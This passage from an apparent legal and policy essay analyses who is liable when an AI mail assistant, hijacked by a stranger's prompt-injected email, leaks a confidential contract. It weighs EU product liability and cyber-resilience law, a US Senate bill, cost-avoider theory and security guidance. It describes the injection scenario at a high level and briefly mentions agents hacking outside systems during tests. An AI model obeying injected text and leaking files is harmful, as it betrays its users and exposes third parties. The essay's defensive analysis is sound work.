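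His reason is that developers choose to build systems they can't fully predict, giving up interpretability for better performance. He thinks it unfair to let them use that unpredictability as a defence. Nobody knows how to build a fully interpretable model that does the same work, so one could object that developers don't have much of a choice. That objection is weaker for the builder of the mail assistant, which may have had no say in how the model works inside but did decide to connect it to private files and an outgoing mail tool.

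Other scholars want smaller changes. In a 2025 article on the liability of AI agents, which Abungu summarises, Maarten Herbosch thinks that negligence law needs only targeted refinements and that liability can follow if the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user. Gabriel Weil would have courts apply a similarly broad test when deciding whether the developer's conduct was a close enough cause of the harm. Matthew van der Merwe and his co-authors are less sure how judges will react, and two courts could well reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

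This debate matters more for failures nobody has seen before than for prompt injection, because by late 2026 a vendor would struggle to argue under any of these tests that the stranger's email was unforeseeable. Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury, so it would not help a firm that had lost only a document.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, settles the first question by including software in its definition of a product. Berbari and Laws explain that this applies whether the software is installed on the customer's device or runs in the cloud as a subscription service. Liability does not depend on fault, so a claimant does not have to show that the maker was careless.

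| Article | Rule | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Software is a product | The maker cannot escape by calling a hosted agent a service |
| 5 and 6 | People can claim for injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data | Companies cannot claim, and data used for professional purposes does not count |
| 7 | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements |
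| 9 and 10 | Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect | A claimant may obtain logs that only the vendor has |
| 11 | A maker can escape liability if the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect | Published attacks make this defence difficult |
| 13 | A third party's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability | The vendor cannot cut its share by blaming the stranger |

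Article 13 differs most from American law. In an example from the directive's introductory text, an outsider exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability in a product. If that vulnerability made the product defective, the maker owes the injured person full compensation, although the maker can try to recover money from the attacker. The injured person's carelessness can still reduce the award, so a vendor could argue that a user was careless to approve the email without reading it.

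These rules would still not help the firm with the leaked contract, because it is a company, the data was for professional use, and nobody destroyed or corrupted the file. The introductory text leaves leaks, as distinct from destroyed data, to data protection law. It also says that purely economic loss and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves. European law has made it easier to prove that an agent is defective, but it has kept its own version of the second hurdle.

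A private user would have a claim in a different case, where a message induces her assistant to delete fifteen years of family photographs and she has no backup. She would have a claim because she is a natural person and the destroyed data was not used professionally. If she could restore the photographs free of charge, she might have no loss to claim.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An assistant released before then stays under the 1985 rules, but a software update that substantially modifies it counts as a new release. Vendors change agents so often that many older ones may come under the new rules fairly soon.

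Member states have to put the directive into national law by the same date. A person cannot normally enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline will usually have to rely on existing national law. Judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot always make up for a missing statute.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

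A second European law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), regulates the design itself. It applies directly in every member state and covers products with digital elements, including software. Article 3 defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in such a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require a coding error or a departure from the vendor's plans, so "Working as Intended" would not be a complete answer to a report about the mail assistant.

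Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products already on the market.

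This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the weakness without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it. The stranger's theft of the contract seems to qualify, though a vendor might argue that the user's broad instruction was a form of permission. A vendor that can't tell the theft from an ordinary reply in its logs may never learn that it has something to report.

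The design duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of their products and ship them with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to protect against unauthorised access and limit the damage from an incident. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the main rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

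These requirements are broad, and a regulator would still have to decide whether a mail assistant that sends files without asking has a secure default. The regulation covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, such as a cloud model behind a laptop app, but it may not cover an agent that people use only through a website.

The Act can strengthen a claim under the Product Liability Directive, though it provides no compensation itself. Under Article 10 of the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. From December 2027, the owner of the lost photographs could use an insecure default to invoke this presumption, if the court accepted that the requirement existed to prevent that kind of loss.

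### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), a US Senate bill, would clear the first hurdle in the United States by classifying AI systems as products, and would allow people to sue over them in federal court. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025 with Josh Hawley, a Republican. According to the sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill's definition of an AI system covers software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions". Because it includes "actions", the definition would fairly clearly cover agents.

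Under the bill described in PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design, giving inadequate warnings, breaching an express warranty, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unfairly waive liability. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Under that wording, a firm that only switched off a confirmation step in the settings could argue that it had done neither.

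The bill might also lower the second hurdle. Berbari and Laws quote its opening findings, which mention harm to businesses and danger to "the financial well-being" of individuals and whole industries. The sponsors evidently had more than physical injuries in mind. But findings explain why Congress is acting and do not create rights, so a court would look to the bill's definition of harm.

Interest in liability has grown since agents began breaking into outside systems during tests. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. This interest has not yet helped the AI LEAD Act advance. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk still listed it as only introduced. The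 bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

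## Which party is best placed to change the design

Several organisations helped make the mail assistant, and the customer decided how to set it up, so it is unclear who should be the defendant in a lawsuit over it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed a way to choose between such parties. He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and efforts to avoid them, and so should usually put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

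In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made the idea easier to apply. In their version, a judge only has to decide who is best placed to compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent and then act on the answer. The judge doesn't have to work out the best precaution. Being best placed takes both knowledge and control, and with AI agents, one party often has the knowledge while another has the control.

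The stranger could have prevented the theft simply by not writing the email. But he may never be found, and a court order to pay wouldn't deter him if he has no money. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem about people who misuse AI systems. That leaves the parties who make, run and use the assistant.

### What each party controls and knows

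| Party | Design choice it controls | What it knows best | Cost of a change | How far the change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training | How often the model obeys injected text | Retraining and testing | Every product that adopts the new model |
| Protocol maintainer | The standard and its official SDKs | How agents and tools connect | Agreement on a new version, then work for every implementer | Every product that adopts the new version |
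| Product builder | Default permissions and checks | What the tools can do and how customers use them | Design, testing and some annoyed customers | All customers, often in one update |
| Deployer | Connected accounts and files | Which documents and recipients are sensitive | Staff time, repeated as files and staff change | One organisation |
| User | The request and any approvals | What the request meant | Attention, every time | One task |

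Improving the model would protect the most people. Weil and colleagues expected a handful of developers to supply the models behind many firms' agents, so a single improvement or weakness could affect thousands of products. But the model developer does not know that a particular contract is confidential or a particular address belongs to the supplier's lawyer.

Many companies also doubt that training is enough. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST. Elastic, CrowdStrike, Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum all argued for at least one fixed rule that software enforces outside the model. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products, and the Forum represents model developers, who would bear less responsibility if somebody else supplied the safeguard. Perplexity's support is more telling because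 it builds agents and would have to implement the rule itself. Its filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), says that millions of users and thousands of enterprises use Perplexity's agents, so a single change to a default could reach many people.

A protocol maintainer could turn a recommended confirmation step into a requirement, but it can't check whether each application shows one. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that MCP's permission controls are only as secure as each implementation. The maintainer has more direct influence through its official SDKs, which is why OX wanted Anthropic to change the MCP launcher there instead of leaving it to each developer.

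Only the user knows for certain whether the stranger should have the contract, but they can use that knowledge only if the product prompts them at the right moment and shows where the file is going.

### One default or five thousand repairs

Suppose 5,000 firms use the mail assistant, and the precaution is the check on recipients. The figures below are invented.

1. The builder spends $500,000 to design, test and release the check, switched on by default.
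2. One firm in five finds it too strict and spends ten hours adjusting it. At $60 an hour, that costs 1,000 × $600 = $600,000, which brings the total to $1.1 million.
3. If the builder does nothing, each firm needs 40 hours to learn about the danger and to write and test its own rule. That costs 5,000 × $2,400 = $12 million.

The builder's default is cheaper unless the firms spend an average of more than $2,300 each on adjusting it. The prompts would interrupt people whoever installed the check, so the interruptions affect whether the check is worth having more than who should supply it.

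The $12 million also assumes that every firm acts. If only 30% do, they spend $3.6 million and the other 3,500 firms stay exposed. Calabresi would count the leaks at those firms as part of the cost of leaving the job to deployers. The example favours a fix by the builder in that it ignores the chance that a badly designed default would have to be withdrawn. It also favours a fix by deployers, because it assumes they can add a check at all, and a firm that rents a hosted assistant can usually change only the settings the builder provides.

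### What only the deployer knows

A builder could reply that no single default is safe for 5,000 firms. A travel agency regularly sends tickets and invoices to people who have never had access to its folders, so checking whether the recipient can already open the file would stop nearly every useful reply. A law firm might want a person to approve every attachment, even when the client can already open the file. The builder doesn't know which kind of customer it has until the customer says so.

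Strict defaults can also backfire. Staff who are tired of prompts may switch the check off, or give much of the company access to a folder so that the assistant stops asking. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting permissions for one task and then revoking them makes agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. The Forum leaves deployers to weigh security against usability.

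This is a good argument for letting deployers decide which files and recipients the rule covers, but a much weaker one for shipping the assistant without a rule. The builder could include the check and let an administrator mark certain folders as safe to share. The travel agency would mark its bookings folder and carry on, while a firm that never opened the settings would still have some protection. By Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the builder seems best placed to supply the check and turn it on, and the deployer is best placed to adjust it.

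Competition may stop a builder from adding the check voluntarily. Customers see prompts every day but may never notice a leak, so the first builder to add the check could lose business to a rival whose agent interrupts them less. Requiring the check of every builder would remove that problem but reduce competition somewhat. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that compliance costs burden small firms more, and one trade group, ACT, warned NIST against guidance that assumes every developer has the resources of a large cloud company.

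If builders bore the whole loss, deployers would have less reason to keep contracts out of the assistant's reach. Courts can deal with this by reducing an award when the claimant was careless too.

### When the flaw is in a shared part

Calabresi's argument is about where the law should put losses. Existing law on shared parts starts from a different question, which is whose part was defective. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a company that sells a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of these situations:

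- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
- The company took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A supplier of a sound component is not responsible for what somebody else builds with it unless the supplier participates substantially in the design. Giving a customer ordinary technical advice doesn't count.

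#### Is a model a raw material?

The comments to section 5 treat basic raw materials even more leniently. Sand or gravel can be contaminated but not badly designed, so the manufacturer that chose it is to blame for a poor use of it. In the best-known dispute of this kind, a company called Vitek used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In 1996 the Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont, which had supplied a material with many safe uses and had not designed the implants.

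A model developer could argue much the same, since its model also writes poems and summarises reports, and the builder connected it to private files and an outgoing mail tool. But unlike a supplier of sand, the developer makes thousands of design decisions, trains the model specifically to call tools, and often advertises how well it resists injection. A court would probably treat the model as a component rather than a raw material.

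The label alone wouldn't make the developer liable. A claimant would still have to show that the model itself was defective, and every model on the market obeys some injected text. The claim would be stronger against a model that failed far more often than others at a similar price, or one that lacked the resistance its developer had advertised. If the fault is the missing check on recipients, the model may be a sound component in a badly designed product. The developer's position changes if its engineers helped the builder decide which actions need approval. Where the model developer also sells the finished assistant, as several do, section 5 doesn't protect the developer, because it made the whole product.

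Weil and colleagues expect US liability for AI failures to fall mostly on developers and providers when a system lacks the necessary ability or pursues the wrong goals, and on users when they tell it to do harm. The stranger's email doesn't fit neatly into either category. An outsider caused the harm on purpose, but he succeeded because the product couldn't identify whose instructions to follow. Weil and colleagues also think users may be liable for relying on a system beyond limits they knew or should have known about. A vendor could try to make that argument against a firm that ignored a clear warning.

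#### Is a protocol a product at all?

A protocol specification is less like a physical part, because it is a text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might count too. An MCP specification falls between the encyclopedia and the chart. A claimant would have a better chance with the official SDKs, because they are software that runs inside other products.

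A standards body may also be liable for negligence. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a case about a man who contracted HIV from a transfusion, New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed patients a duty of care when it set blood-screening standards. Courts elsewhere have refused to hold standards bodies responsible for how others use their standards. The association also inspected and accredited blood banks, which gave it far more control over them than a protocol maintainer has over the products that use its protocol.

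#### The European rule on components

The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids most of the argument over labels. It defines a component to include intangible items, raw materials and related services that a maker integrates into a product or connects to it. If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from the component's manufacturer, the product's manufacturer, or both. Each is liable for the full amount, and they can divide it between them afterwards.

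A component manufacturer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. For the mail assistant, this defence would help a model developer much more than the builder, because the builder decided when the assistant could send files.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A builder that puts such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product. So if a non-profit maintained a flawed SDK and qualified for the exemption, a European claimant would have to seek compensation from the builder. This gives builders a reason to check free components before relying on them, which is roughly what Anthropic told developers to do with MCP.

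### What a contract can shift

The parties often divide these losses in advance by contract. Suppose the firm pays $20,000 a year for the assistant, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a leak costs the firm $300,000, the firm bears at least $280,000 even if it proves its entire claim. If the contract also excludes lost profits, the firm may recover nothing. US courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, although many make an exception for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A model developer can limit what it owes the builder in the same way.

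The cap doesn't bind the supplier whose contract leaked, because the supplier never agreed to it. But the vendor's terms may include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover claims that outsiders bring against the vendor. If the supplier won $100,000 from the vendor, the vendor could ask the firm, as its customer, to reimburse it. An indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can afford to pay, and it doesn't stop the supplier from suing.

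Contract terms protect sellers much less against personal injury claims. Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) generally prevents sellers of new products from using disclaimers to defeat such claims. The EU directive goes further and bars any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under its rules. But those rules don't cover a company's leaked document, so the company's contract would still matter most.

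In theory, a contract can also correct a bad allocation. If the builder could add the check for $500,000 and the 5,000 firms would together lose far more without it, they could each pay $100 to have it added. In practice, somebody has to organise them, and every firm would prefer the others to pay. A bank with thousands of seats can insist on the check before it signs, but a small firm usually accepts the standard terms. It then bears a loss it could not have prevented, which is the result Calabresi wanted accident law to avoid.

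### Whom the guidance asks to act

The clearest official support for changing the builder's default is the set of secure-by-design principles that CISA and its allied counterparts published in 2023, before most agents existed. The agencies asked software manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products with safe settings at no extra charge. They also suggested replacing long guides on how to tighten a product's security with guides on how to loosen it, including the risks. This matches the division of work between builder and deployer fairly closely, but the principles are voluntary.

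The agencies are less definite about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) endorses secure by design and labels each set of measures with its main audience. Fail-safe defaults, the measure that matters most here, appear both in a set for developers and vendors and in a set for vendors and operators. The agencies also recommend that "system designers or operators" decide when an agent needs human approval, which leaves open which of them should decide whether the mail assistant asks before sending a contract.

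In three of the agencies' five scenarios, the trouble begins when the organisation running the agent grants it too much access. None begins with a vendor shipping an unsafe default. The agencies warn that when several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. They advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies. An internal policy can do that for a deployer's own staff, but it can't assign work to a vendor.

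Advice from Britain's NCSC has the same limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agency wants teams to settle before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. This comes closer to assigning duties than a list of controls does, but all the duties fall within the deploying organisation. The NCSC adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain it. A small firm has no power to redesign the product, so it may have to go without it. In August the NCSC followed up with interim advice for organisations that build or run agents, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that formal guidance was still on the way.

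The Frontier Model Forum's brief calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and sorts controls into layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness, and the tools. The harness is the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and tool calls. The Forum sensibly wants guidance to match each party with the layers it controls, but its own list gives tasks only to model developers and deployers. Model developers are to keep working on injection defences, and deployers are to handle isolation, access limits, monitoring and logs. The list defines the companies that supply tools and harnesses but gives them no tasks, even though the Forum describes the harness as a "natural control point" for enforcement. The check on recipients would most naturally go in the harness or the mail tool, so the companies left without a task are the ones best placed to add it.

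NIST has gathered advice on securing agents but has not yet divided that work among the parties involved. Its January request for information (Federal Register, 2026) cited its own research on agent hijacking. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and that trade associations wanted any guidance to stay voluntary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft is meant for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern these systems, and is intended to supply a common vocabulary for later standards.

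All of this guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require manufacturers to ship secure defaults from December 2027. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary standards rarely stay optional in practice. They expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to be included in government purchasing rules and insurers' criteria. If so, it will matter a great deal whether NIST's later standards make the builder responsible for supplying the check on recipients or only list it as a measure to consider, without specifying who should supply it.
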